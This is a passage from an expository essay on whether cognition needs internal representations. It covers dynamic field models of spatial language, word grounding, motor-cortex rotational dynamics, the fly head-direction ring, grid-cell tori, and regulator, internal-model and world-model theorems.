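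To find the tree, the network has to apply "left of" wherever the lake is. Suppose the lake is at 10, measured from the left, and there are big trees at 6 and 12. Another field has one axis for tree position and one for lake position, and peaks form at (6, 10) and (12, 10). Connections then sum the activity along each diagonal, where tree position minus lake position is constant. The output has peaks at 6 − 10 = −4 and 12 − 10 = 2. A circuit that responds to negative values can now pick out the tree at 6, and the same circuit works for any other landmark.

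The network searches in steps. It selects a candidate, checks its relations to things it has already found, stores its location under its label, and goes on to the next label. If a relation doesn't hold, it tries another candidate. In the example it finds the lake and the house before the tree, and then looks for the ball. Two groups of neurons control the sequence without a clock or central program. One stays active while a step is under way, and the other becomes active when the step has succeeded. The second group then suppresses the first, whose peak collapses in a bifurcation, and this lets the next peak form.

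Sabinasz and colleagues' model leaves out some of the hardest work. They fill in the labels before the simulation starts, so the model doesn't explain how anyone gets from the sentence to the table. They chose four labels to match estimates of how much people can hold in visual memory, so the limit is built into the model. They have no quantitative data on how people interpret nested phrases, though parts of the model fit earlier experiments, including one in which people rated spatial relations. Scaling up is also uncertain. The cortex has room for the hundreds of thousands of concepts people know, but connecting each of them to the labelled structure would take too much wiring. Sabinasz and colleagues suggest that the brain might have several such structures, each serving some of the concepts.

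The model still answers part of Port's doubt, because it shows how discrete, ordered steps can arise in a system that changes continuously. But it uses representations at every stage, which is what Sabinasz and colleagues call its peaks. For instance, the stored location of the lake guides the search for the tree after the network has stopped attending to the lake. An admirer of Brooks could object that the network could look at the lake again, since it is still in the scene. But to do that, the network needs information about where the lake is, or at least that it should look for a lake, and the stored pattern supplies both.

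This result strongly supports the modelling claim but gives little support to the no-extras claim. Of the three models, only the one for the rods works without representations, and it leaves out the process where they might be found.

### How words come loose from events

Sabinasz and colleagues start from words that already have meanings and connect them to a scene. The psychologist Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi instead treats language as a system of constraints that people can reuse to shape what they do together, an account she and Nomikou develop further in *Beyond mechanistic interaction* (2015). When two people carry a sofa upstairs and one calls "lift", the word doesn't have to stand for anything to change how the other person moves. The word changes over generations, while the carrying changes from second to second, so the slow process constrains the fast one.

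This fits dynamics well, but people also use words that have nothing to do with their surroundings. A child may first hear "one, two, three" as a chant for climbing stairs, and a few years later add two and three without any stairs nearby. In *What Dynamic Approaches Have Taught Us About Cognition*, Rączaszek-Leonardi asks how a form that a living creature uses can become partly detached, or "ungrounded", from the stream of events, so that people can manipulate it by rules. This reverses the older symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols that a machine manipulates by rules could connect to the world. She thinks neither computational nor dynamical approaches have adequately explained ungrounding.

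Her answer, developed with the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, is that at some stage in infancy, relations between words begin to do what the words' direct effects on interaction did before. Deacon explains these relations using Charles Peirce's three kinds of sign: icons, which resemble their objects; indices, which are connected to their objects as smoke is to fire; and symbols.

Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, accept that words act as constraints but think that Peirce's scheme brings back the grounding problem, because it separates a sign from the object it has to be connected to. They add that human interaction contains no pure icons or pure indices from which symbols could develop. They would instead treat words as affordances. On their account, people first perceive what an utterance lets them do and only later, if at all, notice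 its form as something separate.

That is plausible for the word "lift". It is less helpful for the child doing sums, because saying that forms can become available in their own right describes the change without explaining it. Their proposal also has no counterpart to the field equation, which makes a testable prediction about how far a four-year-old's search drifts.

Gregoromichelaki and Mills test their view on large language models, which learn by predicting text. They reject some critics' claim that these systems have only the forms of language and lack meaning because nothing connects their words to the world. They point out that models such as GPT-4 respond appropriately to what users ask, and that systems trained on text, images and sound together carry concepts from one medium to another. They infer that human texts contain enough structure for a learner to acquire part of a community's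 way of understanding the world. In their view, the models they discuss differ from people because they are not coupled to a physical environment and learn almost nothing after training, apart from temporary adjustments within a conversation, whereas people learn as they act.

The success of language models supports one part of Rączaszek-Leonardi's picture, that relations between words can do a great deal without the events the words are about. It is much weaker evidence about how children come to use words this way. A child first hears the counting chant on the stairs and later learns to use it without them, whereas a model trained on text learns the words without ever encountering stairs.

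## What recordings from brains show

Schöner's fields are based on the assumption that the joint activity of many neurons behaves like a few continuous quantities. Neuroscientists can now check this by recording from dozens or hundreds of neurons while an animal moves, navigates or chooses. These recordings have also reopened the argument over representation by adding evidence from real brains.

### From many neurons to one point

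A neuron's firing rate is the number of electrical pulses it sends per second. If you record two neurons and plot one rate against the other, their joint activity at any moment is a point on the graph. With 218 neurons, the graph has 218 axes, but the activity is still a single point, which traces a path as the rates change. Nobody can draw 218 axes, so researchers look for the few directions in which the point mostly moves.

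If neuron A fires at 10, 20 and 30 pulses per second at three successive moments, and neuron B at 5, 10 and 15, plotting one rate against the other gives three points on a straight line. One number, the distance along the line, then gives both firing rates. Principal component analysis does something similar for any number of neurons. It finds the direction along which the recorded points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they spread out next most, and so on. If the first few directions account for most of the spread, a path in those few dimensions summarises the activity of the whole population fairly well.

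This method ignores what the animal is doing, but another uses the task to choose the directions. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* applies it to two monkeys who had to notice when the better of two choices had changed. In each session, electrodes recorded 573 to 1,023 neurons at once. The researchers measured how strongly each neuron's activity varied with the monkey's choice, and combined these strengths into a "choice" direction. They found another direction for the probability that a reversal had happened. The resulting path is easy to interpret, but partly because the researchers chose beforehand which quantities to look for. As with the interneurons in Fitzpatrick's agent, neural activity can vary with a quantity even if the animal doesn't use that activity to keep track of it.

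### Does motor cortex describe movements or produce them?

The motor cortex is a region of the brain involved in voluntary movement. For decades, most researchers who studied it asked which features of a movement each neuron represents. On this view, a neuron's firing rate r depends on the movement at that moment:

r(t) = f(direction(t), speed(t), …)

The dynamical alternative has a different form:

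dr/dt = f(r) + u(t)

Here r stands for the firing rates of all the neurons, f for the effect of their current activity on how that activity changes, and u for input from outside. Activity at one moment largely determines activity at the next, and it produces movement through its effect on the muscles.

According to *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the first view had run into difficulties because neurons often seemed to represent several features of a movement at once, and these features could change between tasks or even partway through one movement.

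The best-known evidence for the second view is *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, a 2012 study by Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues. Four monkeys saw a target on a screen, waited for up to a second, and reached for it at a signal. Some reaches were straight and others curved around barriers. The researchers recorded 469 neurons with single electrodes and made another 364 recordings with arrays implanted in two of the monkeys. They averaged each neuron's activity over many repetitions of the same reach.

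Churchland and colleagues reduced each population's activity to six dimensions and fitted a rule that allows only rotation. In one plane, the rule is

dx/dt = −ωy

dy/dt = ωx

A positive x pushes y up, and a positive y pushes x down, so the point circles the centre at a constant distance. The speed of rotation, ω, was between 8.8 and 13.5 radians per second in two of the monkeys, so the point would turn through roughly 100 to 155 degrees in the 200 milliseconds the researchers analysed.

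Churchland and colleagues found that neural activity rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when the hand went in opposite directions. The plane that best captured the rotation accounted for 28% of the variation in the data on average, and the best two or three planes together for 50–70%. The activity just before the movement set the starting point of the rotation, which made the rest of the path reasonably predictable. The researchers also found rotation in a swimming leech and a walking monkey, which they expected because those movements repeat. The rotation during reaching was surprising because a single reach doesn't repeat.

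They also tested the prediction that if neurons represent the hand's speed and position, their activity should unfold faster when the reach is faster. Instead, the activity rotated slightly more slowly in fast reaches than in slow ones (8.8 against 9.8 radians per second in one monkey, 12.2 against 13.5 in another) and traced larger circles.

Finally, Churchland and colleagues showed that rotations could drive a movement that isn't rhythmic. They added a fast rotation to a slow one and reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they could choose the size and timing of both rotations separately for every reach. They nevertheless concluded that the motor cortex increasingly looks like "an engine of movement that uses lawful dynamics".

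### Other ways to get a rotation

If one neuron always peaks a quarter of a cycle after another, plotting their firing rates against each other gives a circle, whatever causes the delay. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, argued that the result from the monkeys reflects little more than this kind of delay. They reanalysed 218 neurons from the original study and found that the neurons peaked in roughly the same order in all 108 types of reach.

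They then simulated 218 neurons with no connection to movement. Each neuron had a single burst of random size, one millisecond after the previous neuron's. The analysis still produced circles, as long as the bursts started earlier in some conditions than in others. When all the neurons peaked together, it produced none. So a rotation shows that neurons fire in a consistent order, but not why. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes the order to waves of activity that spread across the neurons.

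Churchland and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They had simulated neurons that represent the hand's velocity, and found no consistent rotation. But Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, got rotations from such neurons by giving them different time lags. They still favoured the dynamical view, because shuffling each neuron's responses among the types of reach affected the rotations in the recordings but not those in the simulation.

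Lebedev and colleagues distrust this test. Shuffling makes the population's response nearly the same for every reach, and the standard analysis first subtracts the average response, so little remains that could show rotation. When they delayed half of the shuffled responses by 100 milliseconds, the circles reappeared. The analysis method may therefore be the reason no rotation was found after shuffling. Lebedev and colleagues seem to be right about this, but their argument only removes a reason for preferring the dynamical view and doesn't show that the neurons represent velocity.

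A separate objection accepts that the dynamics are real but attributes them to the feedback loop between the brain and the body. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained artificial networks to move a simulated arm and correct its position when something pushed it. The networks received signals from the arm after a delay of 50 milliseconds. Their activity rotated even without connections between units in the same layer, so the loop through the arm was enough to produce rotations. In monkeys whose arms were pushed, the researchers found rotations in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position.

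As with the heater and the room, the pattern can belong to the whole loop rather than to the motor cortex alone. Churchland and colleagues pointed out that feedback from the moving arm can't explain the first 150 milliseconds or so of the activity, because the hand hasn't yet moved. Signals from other parts of the brain could explain it, however. *Revisiting the “Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery”* describes an experiment in mice in which silencing the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, disrupted both the path of cortical activity and the reach.

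Yin and colleagues found a clearer sign of outside input in two people with spinal cord injuries who moved a cursor using electrodes in the motor cortex. Some movements were quick, and others were slow because the researchers had made the cursor less responsive. One participant took an average of 0.43 seconds for the quick movements and 1.91 seconds for the slow ones. For a given direction, both kinds began from similar neural states. If the motor cortex ran by itself, the same starting state would have to lead to the same path. But in the slow movements, the activity changed rapidly at first, then its rate of change fell by about 92% and the activity stayed nearly still until the cursor arrived. Yin and colleagues infer that other areas were sending a sustained input. Because moving a cursor this way differs from moving an arm, the result doesn't refute the original claim about quick, practised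 reaches, but it limits how far that claim extends.

Whether neural activity rotates also depends on the type of movement. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* reports that rotations are weak or absent when monkeys shape their hands to grasp an object. Rotation is therefore not a general principle of how the motor cortex works.

### Asking for the path in reverse

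All these analyses look for a pattern in activity that the animal produces anyway. A stronger test is to ask the animal to produce different activity. Emily Oby, Alan Degenhart, Aaron Batista, Byron Yu and colleagues did this in a 2025 study using a brain-computer interface, a device that turns neural activity into cursor movements. Since the experimenters choose how activity moves the cursor, they can show a monkey the path its activity is taking and reward it for producing a different one.

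The dynamical equation shows why this is a good test. Left to itself, the activity changes at the rate f(r). To follow the same path backwards at the same speed, it has to change at −f(r), so the outside input u must equal −2f(r) at every point, enough to cancel the natural flow and supply an equal flow the other way. A monkey with feedback and a reason to try might manage this if the connections between neurons contribute little to f, but should fail if they determine most of it.

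The monkeys found it nearly impossible to move their neural activity backwards along its usual path or sideways off it, even after long practice, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025). Pecchia's *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity* adds that the monkeys could see how to violate the sequence and would have earned a reward for doing so.

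This answers part of Lebedev and colleagues' objection. The monkeys couldn't change the order in which their neurons fired when the task required it, so that order is not just a by-product of the order of events in a particular reach. But the constraint could equally come from a larger circuit that includes the motor cortex, rather than from the motor cortex alone.

The result also covers only one to two hours of practice. Yu thinks a change in the sequences would presumably mean the animal had learned a new skill, which may take much longer. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, compares the limit to the plateau a tennis player reaches after hours of practising a serve.

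### The fly's compass

In the fruit fly, the dynamics of one small group of neurons look much more like a representation. The neurons form a ring in a doughnut-shaped part of the brain, and at any moment only one part of the ring is very active. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* reports that when a tethered fly turns while walking in virtual surroundings, this "bump" of activity moves around the ring, so its position tracks the fly's heading.

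The bump doesn't depend on what the fly currently sees. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* reports that it persists in darkness and still shifts when the fly turns. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* reports that it also stays in place when the fly stands still.

According to *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021), neurons in the ring excite their neighbours and inhibit the whole ring, so the bump sustains itself much as a peak does in the model of infants' reaching. The bistable switch had two stable states, but a ring like this has one for every heading. After a disturbance, the bump recovers its shape but stays wherever on the ring the disturbance moved it.

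A second population of neurons carries a signal of how fast the fly is turning and pushes the bump round accordingly. If θ is the bump's position, then

dθ/dt = signalled speed of turning

The circuit adds up turns, much as the emulator adds up movements of the hand, and it can get the sum wrong. If the signal were 5% too small, then after the fly turned a full circle in the dark, the bump would be 18 degrees short of the fly's true heading. Seeing a landmark corrects the bump's position.

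The ring therefore meets several conditions for a structural representation. Neighbouring positions correspond to neighbouring headings, the match survives without the landmark, and new input can correct a mismatch. The remaining condition is that the fly uses the bump to guide its behaviour. An animal that combines its heading with distance travelled can work out the way home, but the fact that the bump tracks heading doesn't show that the fly uses it. The direct test is to shift the bump artificially and see whether the fly changes course to compensate, even though it hadn't strayed.

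### The torus in a sleeping rat

Grid cells are neurons near the rat's hippocampus. Each one fires at many places on the floor, which form a regular pattern of triangles. Cells whose patterns have the same spacing form a group called a module.

The repetition determines the shape of the path that a module's activity takes. In a simplified case where the pattern is square and repeats every 50 cm, the module is in the same state whether the rat is 20 cm or 70 cm from the west wall. Walking east therefore takes the module's activity round a loop every 50 cm, and walking north takes it round a different loop. The module's possible states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which has two independent loops of this kind.

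Researchers look for a torus in the recordings with a method called persistent cohomology. It replaces each recorded point with a small ball, grows the balls until they merge, and tracks which holes last over a wide range of ball sizes. A torus has two lasting loops and one enclosed cavity. Maps of single cells are a poor substitute for this test because simulated networks with differently shaped attractors can produce cells with very similar maps, as *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* found.

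A torus found in a walking rat's neural activity could be imposed by periodic input or generated by the network itself, a distinction drawn in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* describes a way to tell the two apart by recording the same neurons while the rats slept in an opaque box. The torus was present in five of six modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module showed no torus in either sleep stage, perhaps because the researchers had recorded only 72 of its cells.

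This is good evidence that the shape comes largely from the rat's brain rather than from what it is sensing. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also found a torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still, although a wheel allows movement in only one dimension. However, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* that rhythmic activity plays a key role in making the torus appear, so some of what the method detects may depend on the brain's rhythms as well as on its permanent wiring.

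A sleeping rat's neural activity can move over the torus without representing where the rat is. The recordings therefore show that the rat has a structure suited to mapping space, but not that the rat uses it as a map. Showing that requires evidence from waking behaviour, such as rats losing their way in a predictable direction when researchers displace the activity.

### Two renaissances

Favela, who ran the survey on the word "representation" with Machery, thinks that work on neural populations has revived van Gelder's hypothesis in a broader form, covering brains as well as whole agents. He calls this a renaissance because dynamical models already had a central place in neuroscience in the 1950s. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse with four linked differential equations. Richard FitzHugh and Jin-Ichi Nagumo later captured much of the same behaviour with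 two, one for voltage and one for recovery. (With the recovery variable held still, the first of these is the bistable equation in different units.)

Favela's main modern example is the study of reaching. The pattern of neural activity during a reach rotates in the same direction whichever way the arm moves, so the rotation doesn't depict the arm's movement. On his reading, reaches result from regular dynamics, and the brain doesn't have to represent the desired movement to produce it. He argues only that neuroscientists shouldn't assume they need the concept of representation, not that they should abandon it.

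That conclusion is reasonable, and the nerve impulse supports it well, since nobody needs representations to explain how a voltage travels along a nerve. The argument from reaching is weaker. A rotation doesn't resemble a reach, but this shows only that the rotation isn't a picture of it, and words also represent things without resembling them. The activity before the go signal is a fair candidate for a representation because it differs from one planned reach to another, exists before the reach, and helps determine what the arm will do.

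Favela could reply that a drawn bow also determines an arrow's flight in advance without representing it. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to know whether other parts of the brain use the preparatory activity as information about the coming reach, for instance to revise the plan when the target moves, and the rotations don't show whether they do.

Most neuroscientists who study these dynamics see them as a way the brain computes rather than an alternative to computation. Oby also speaks of a renaissance, but she means the return of computation through neural dynamics. Pecchia describes one-way sequences as a hallmark of computation in the network models that inspired the experiment. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, start by assuming that neural populations compute, and that different computations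 probably need different dynamics. Two of them had worked on the 2012 study, which expressed the hope of getting past the controversy over what single neurons "represent". *From Modules to Movement* (2026), a review of theories of motor control, concludes that even the dynamical approaches rely on specialised computational modules.

Part of this disagreement is about wording. These researchers mean only that the dynamics solve a problem in Marr's sense, not that neurons run a program on discrete symbols.

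The ring of neurons that forms the fly's compass can be described entirely in terms of excitation, inhibition and a moving bump of activity. But to explain why a second population of neurons has to signal the speed of turning rather than, say, the brightness of the light, we also have to say that the ring keeps track of heading, and that it does so in the dark by adding up turns. The motor cortex is a harder case, because researchers still disagree about what problem the rotations in its activity solve.

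### Simulating a whole animal

A recording samples a small part of a brain, so a result could always be due to neurons that the electrodes missed. Simulating an entire circuit avoids this problem. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* simulated the whole protocerebral bridge, a structure in the fly's compass system, and the model neurons produced a ring attractor.

Fellous and colleagues want researchers to build simulated animals with realistic bodies in physically realistic worlds. They want each adjustable quantity in such a model to correspond to an experiment that could be done on the real animal. Researchers could also run many copies of the simulation from slightly different starting states to estimate how reliably an animal's neural state predicts what it will do next.

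A simulation of a fly's whole nervous system in its body would allow experiments that are difficult in a living fly. Researchers could cut the signals from the body and see which dynamics survive, which is the point of disagreement between Kalidindi and colleagues and those who think the motor cortex generates its dynamics on its own. They could also move the compass bump by any amount and follow the effects through every neuron to the legs. They would then know as much about the fly as Beer knew about his circle catcher, but with many thousands of equations instead of 16. They would still have to work out which of its states the fly uses and for what.

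## Whether a successful agent must contain a model of its world

A mathematical proof that every successful animal contains an internal model would make it unnecessary to search a simulated fly for one. Several theorems look like such a proof, and people often cite them by slogans such as "every good regulator must be a model". What each theorem proves depends on how it defines "good" and "model", and those definitions differ a great deal.

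### A thermostat that never acts

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, set out to prove that regulation requires modelling. They concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

Their setting has a system whose state S varies at random, a regulator that gives a response R, and an outcome Z that depends on S and R. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

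Suppose the system is the weather and the regulator is a thermostat with three possible responses:

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | cold | cold |
| Mild | hot | comfortable | cold |
| Hot | hot | hot | comfortable |

Cold, mild and hot weather are equally likely. The thermostat heats in cold weather and cools in hot weather, but in mild weather it either heats or does nothing, at random with equal probability. Overall, the room is comfortable five times out of six and hot one time in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the thermostat always did nothing in mild weather, the entropy would be zero.

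The proof generalises this. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more likely. So an optimal regulator never varies its response to a state in a way that changes the outcome. If the two responses lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random adds unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives a fixed response to each state, or R = h(S).

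In this sense, a thermostat "models" the weather if its response is a function of the weather, and a thermostat that never acts can meet that definition. In a house so well insulated that it stays comfortable in all weathers without heating or cooling, such a thermostat is optimal and as simple as possible, and its constant response is still a function of the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes this point about constant regulators, and adds that low entropy needn't be desirable. A thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would also count as good.

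Conant and Ashby accepted that some equally successful regulators are not models, and called these unnecessarily complex. Their proof also gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so it never has to infer that state. The theorem does not cover Watt's governor, because the engine's speed still varies a little with the load.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives conditions under which a regulator must contain something that deserves to be called a model. Information must arrive in two rounds, with the regulator storing something in between. The regulator must store as little as it can while still choosing optimally. The possible problems in the second round must be varied enough that any difference in what the first round revealed could affect the best choice. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's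 states given the first round of information.

Suppose an agent has to compare the sizes of two falling objects, and the first has size 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the second always has size 2.5, the agent needs to store only whether the first was larger or smaller than 2.5. If the second can have size 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, the agent has to store which of the four sizes it saw. This is a good argument that the agent needs a stand-in for the first object's size, but the stand-in could still be the agent's position on the floor.

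### A copy of the hills

Control engineers proved a more demanding result, the internal model principle, in the 1970s. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, informally states that a good controller contains a model of whatever process generates the signals it has to follow.

A car's cruise control shows why. Let v be the difference between the car's speed and the chosen speed, and let d be the effect of the slope. A controller that simply pushes harder the larger the error gives

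dv/dt = d − 0.5v

On a hill with d = −1, v settles at −2, so the car goes 2 km/h too slowly for as long as the hill lasts. The controller pushes only when there is an error, so some error has to remain. The governor falls short under a heavier load for the same reason. Now let a quantity z add up the error:

dv/dt = d − 0.5v − 0.1z

dz/dt = v

The system reaches equilibrium only when v is zero, and z is then −10. On a hill of any constant slope, the error goes to zero and z settles at a value proportional to the slope, although the car has no slope sensor.

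The "model" is the equation for z. A constant slope obeys dd/dt = 0, and once the error is zero, z obeys dz/dt = 0. If the disturbance rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need an oscillator with the same frequency. Wonham's general version uses discrete steps. Let w be the state of the process that generates the signals, and γ(w) the state the controller has settled into when the process is at w. If α_E is the rule for one step of the process and α_C the rule for one step of the controller, then

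α_C(γ(w)) = γ(α_E(w))

and different values of w go with different values of γ(w). In words, the controller's states step along in time with the states outside, without receiving any correction.

The proof of the internal model principle requires, among other conditions, that regulation be perfect and that the controller respond only to errors. Sontag explains in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* that without assuming this kind of feedback, a further condition is needed, because a device whose output is always zero regulates perfectly and contains no model. Bruce Francis and Wonham excluded such devices by requiring the controller to keep working when the rest of the machine changes. Sontag instead requires the output to react briefly to any sudden change in the signal. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) argues that at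 least one assumption in another standard derivation is hard to motivate.

Sontag applies the result to the bacterium *E. coli*, which responds to a change in the concentration of a chemical and then returns to its normal activity. In a two-equation model, the total amount of receptor changes at a rate equal to the gap between the receptors' current activity and their resting activity. This total therefore plays the same role in the bacterium as z does in the cruise control.

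This comes closer to representation than Conant and Ashby's theorem does. The quantity z varies with the slope, and the controller uses it to cancel the slope's effect, much as the emulator uses its running total of movements. But the model is very limited. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) points out, the principle requires a copy of the process that generates the signals, not of the thing being controlled. The cruise control's model of hills is only that a slope stays the same for a while, and it needs no model of the car. An animal that can tolerate a small error needs no copy of either kind.

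### What a heater "believes"

Both theorems concern whether a regulator resembles something outside it, whereas Virgo and colleagues ask whether an observer can consistently describe an agent as having beliefs.

Take a heater that raises a room's temperature by one degree per step when it is on and lets it fall by one degree when it is off. It switches off when a sensor signals that the room has reached 22 degrees, and on when the sensor signals 18. The goal is to stay between 18 and 22. If the heater is on and the room is anywhere from 18 to 21, or the heater is off and the room is anywhere from 19 to 22, the pair will never leave this set of combinations. Call the set R. An observer can now define what the heater believes in state x as

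ψ(x) = all room states y for which (x, y) is in R

When the heater is on, it "believes" that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees. Its beliefs also change as they should. Someone who knew this, warmed the room by one degree and then got the signal for 22 would conclude that the room was at 22. The heater switches off and now "believes" that the room is between 19 and 22, which is vaguer but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting.

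They prove, without assuming perfect regulation or full information, that an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within a set of good states if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The goal may concern the surroundings, such as a room's temperature, or the agent's own body.

The theorem covers every regulator because it allows trivial models. A doorstop has only one state, so it has one unchanging belief, that the door is in some acceptable position. A detective who eliminates suspects has beliefs that change as the case develops. Most agents fall in between, and Virgo and colleagues think more can be said about how much an agent's beliefs depend on its state.

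They also stress that the observer must choose what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which set R to use. Like Dennett, they hold that the patterns that allow an interpretation are real even though the interpretation is optional. The result is compatible with the no-extras claim, since the beliefs come from the equations and add nothing to them. But it is not an argument against representation, because the detective's beliefs come from the same construction.

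### Reading a world off an agent's choices

A repair robot has to fix a machine or, if it can't, fetch an engineer. If it fetches the engineer without trying the repair, we can infer something about how likely the repair is to succeed. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem based on this kind of inference.

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use the term "world model" for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it for an approximation to the probabilities P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, that these probabilities are fixed, and that the agent always sees the current state. The agent chooses actions based on a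 goal and its history. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof can be illustrated with a door that opens on 30% of pushes. An experimenter gives the agent a goal it can pursue in two ways. If it first steps left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in 20 pushes. If it first steps right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When k is 5, going left has a 42% chance of success, so the best agent goes right. When k is 6, going left has a 61% chance, so it goes left. From the switch at 6, the experimenter estimates the door's probability of opening as 6/20, or 0.3, without looking inside the agent or pushing the door.

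Repeating this for every action in every state gives an estimate P̂ of the whole set of probabilities, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.3 and an agent that never falls short of the best, the error bound is 0.065 when n is 101 and 0.0065 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have learned accurate probabilities if it can handle long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can recover nothing about these probabilities from an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action. In an experiment, they trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

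Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, whose slogan was that the world is its own best model. It answers him for goals like the one with the door. The agent has to step left or right before it pushes anything, so it can't see the results of its pushes before choosing a side. But Brooks's robots and the passive walkers pursue a few built-in goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

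*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds, with a larger error, for agents that act partly at random and for agents that can't see the full state, as long as δ is below one half. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because only the first choice requires calculation. After that, the agent can satisfy the goals as well as any other agent by moving at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually make enough pushes. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false, and that an optimal agent wouldn't have to know the world if the goals concerned what it observes instead of the true states.

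### Recoverable or used?

An experimenter may be able to work out the door's probability from an agent's choices even if the agent doesn't use that probability. Suppose the agent contains only a table with 21 rows, one for each k from 0 to 20, and each row holds the word "left" or "right". An experimenter could work out the probability of 0.3 from this table to within a few hundredths. But nothing in the agent predicts what the door will do. If someone oiled the hinges, the agent would have no stored probability to adjust and would need new entries in its table. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it.

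One can object that no real agent could store a table of answers for all its goals. In a world with only two states and two actions, the number of possible goals with two subgoals has nearly 700 digits, although many of these goals are equivalent. An agent that handles them all has to generate its answers from something far more compact, and a set of probabilities is an obvious candidate. This seems a good reason to expect general agents to use models, but the theorem doesn't contain this argument about storage, and its proof needs only a small set of goals.

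Finding out whether an agent uses a model requires looking inside it, as does Ramsey's test of whether a state does a representation's job. Researchers sometimes find activity in an artificial neural network that seems to encode the position in a board game. They alter that activity and check whether the network then plays as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circularity, because assuming that the agent will adapt sensibly to the alteration already amounts to assuming a model. The warning would be fair if researchers took the adaptation for granted, but they can observe whether it happens. The agent with the table would fail the test, because it has no activity that encodes the door.

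### Beliefs from random motion

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a far more general link between equations of motion and beliefs. According to his free energy principle, anything that persists and has a boundary will look as if it were drawing inferences about what lies beyond the boundary. Three metal blocks in a row are enough to show the reasoning. Let η, b and μ be the temperatures of the left, middle and right blocks, measured from the temperature of the air:

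dη/dt = b − 2η + noise

db/dt = η + μ − 3b + noise

dμ/dt = b − 2μ + noise

Each block loses heat to the air and exchanges heat with the blocks it touches, and small random influences of equal strength disturb all three. The reasoning then has four steps:

1. **A steady distribution.** Over a long time, the blocks spend a definite share of their time near each combination of temperatures. Let p be the probability of a state in this sense. Its surprise is −log p, so rare states are surprising.
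2. **A boundary.** Call the right block the inside, the left block the outside and the middle block the boundary. At any given boundary temperature, the inside and outside temperatures vary independently of each other. Statisticians call a boundary with this property a Markov blanket.
3. **Beliefs.** When the boundary is at 4 degrees, the outside averages 2 degrees, and so does the inside. So one can treat the inside temperature μ as encoding a belief q about the outside, namely a bell curve centred on μ.
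4. **Free energy.** Define F = −log p(b) + D, where D measures how far the belief q is from the true probabilities of the outside temperatures given b. D is zero when they match, so F is never smaller than the surprise of the boundary state.

Suppose the boundary is at 4 degrees and the inside at 3. The inside then represents a belief that the outside is at about 3 degrees, but the best estimate is 2. The equation gives dμ/dt = 4 − 6 = −2, so the inside cools towards 2 and F falls. This cooling has the same mathematical form as the correction of a mistaken belief.

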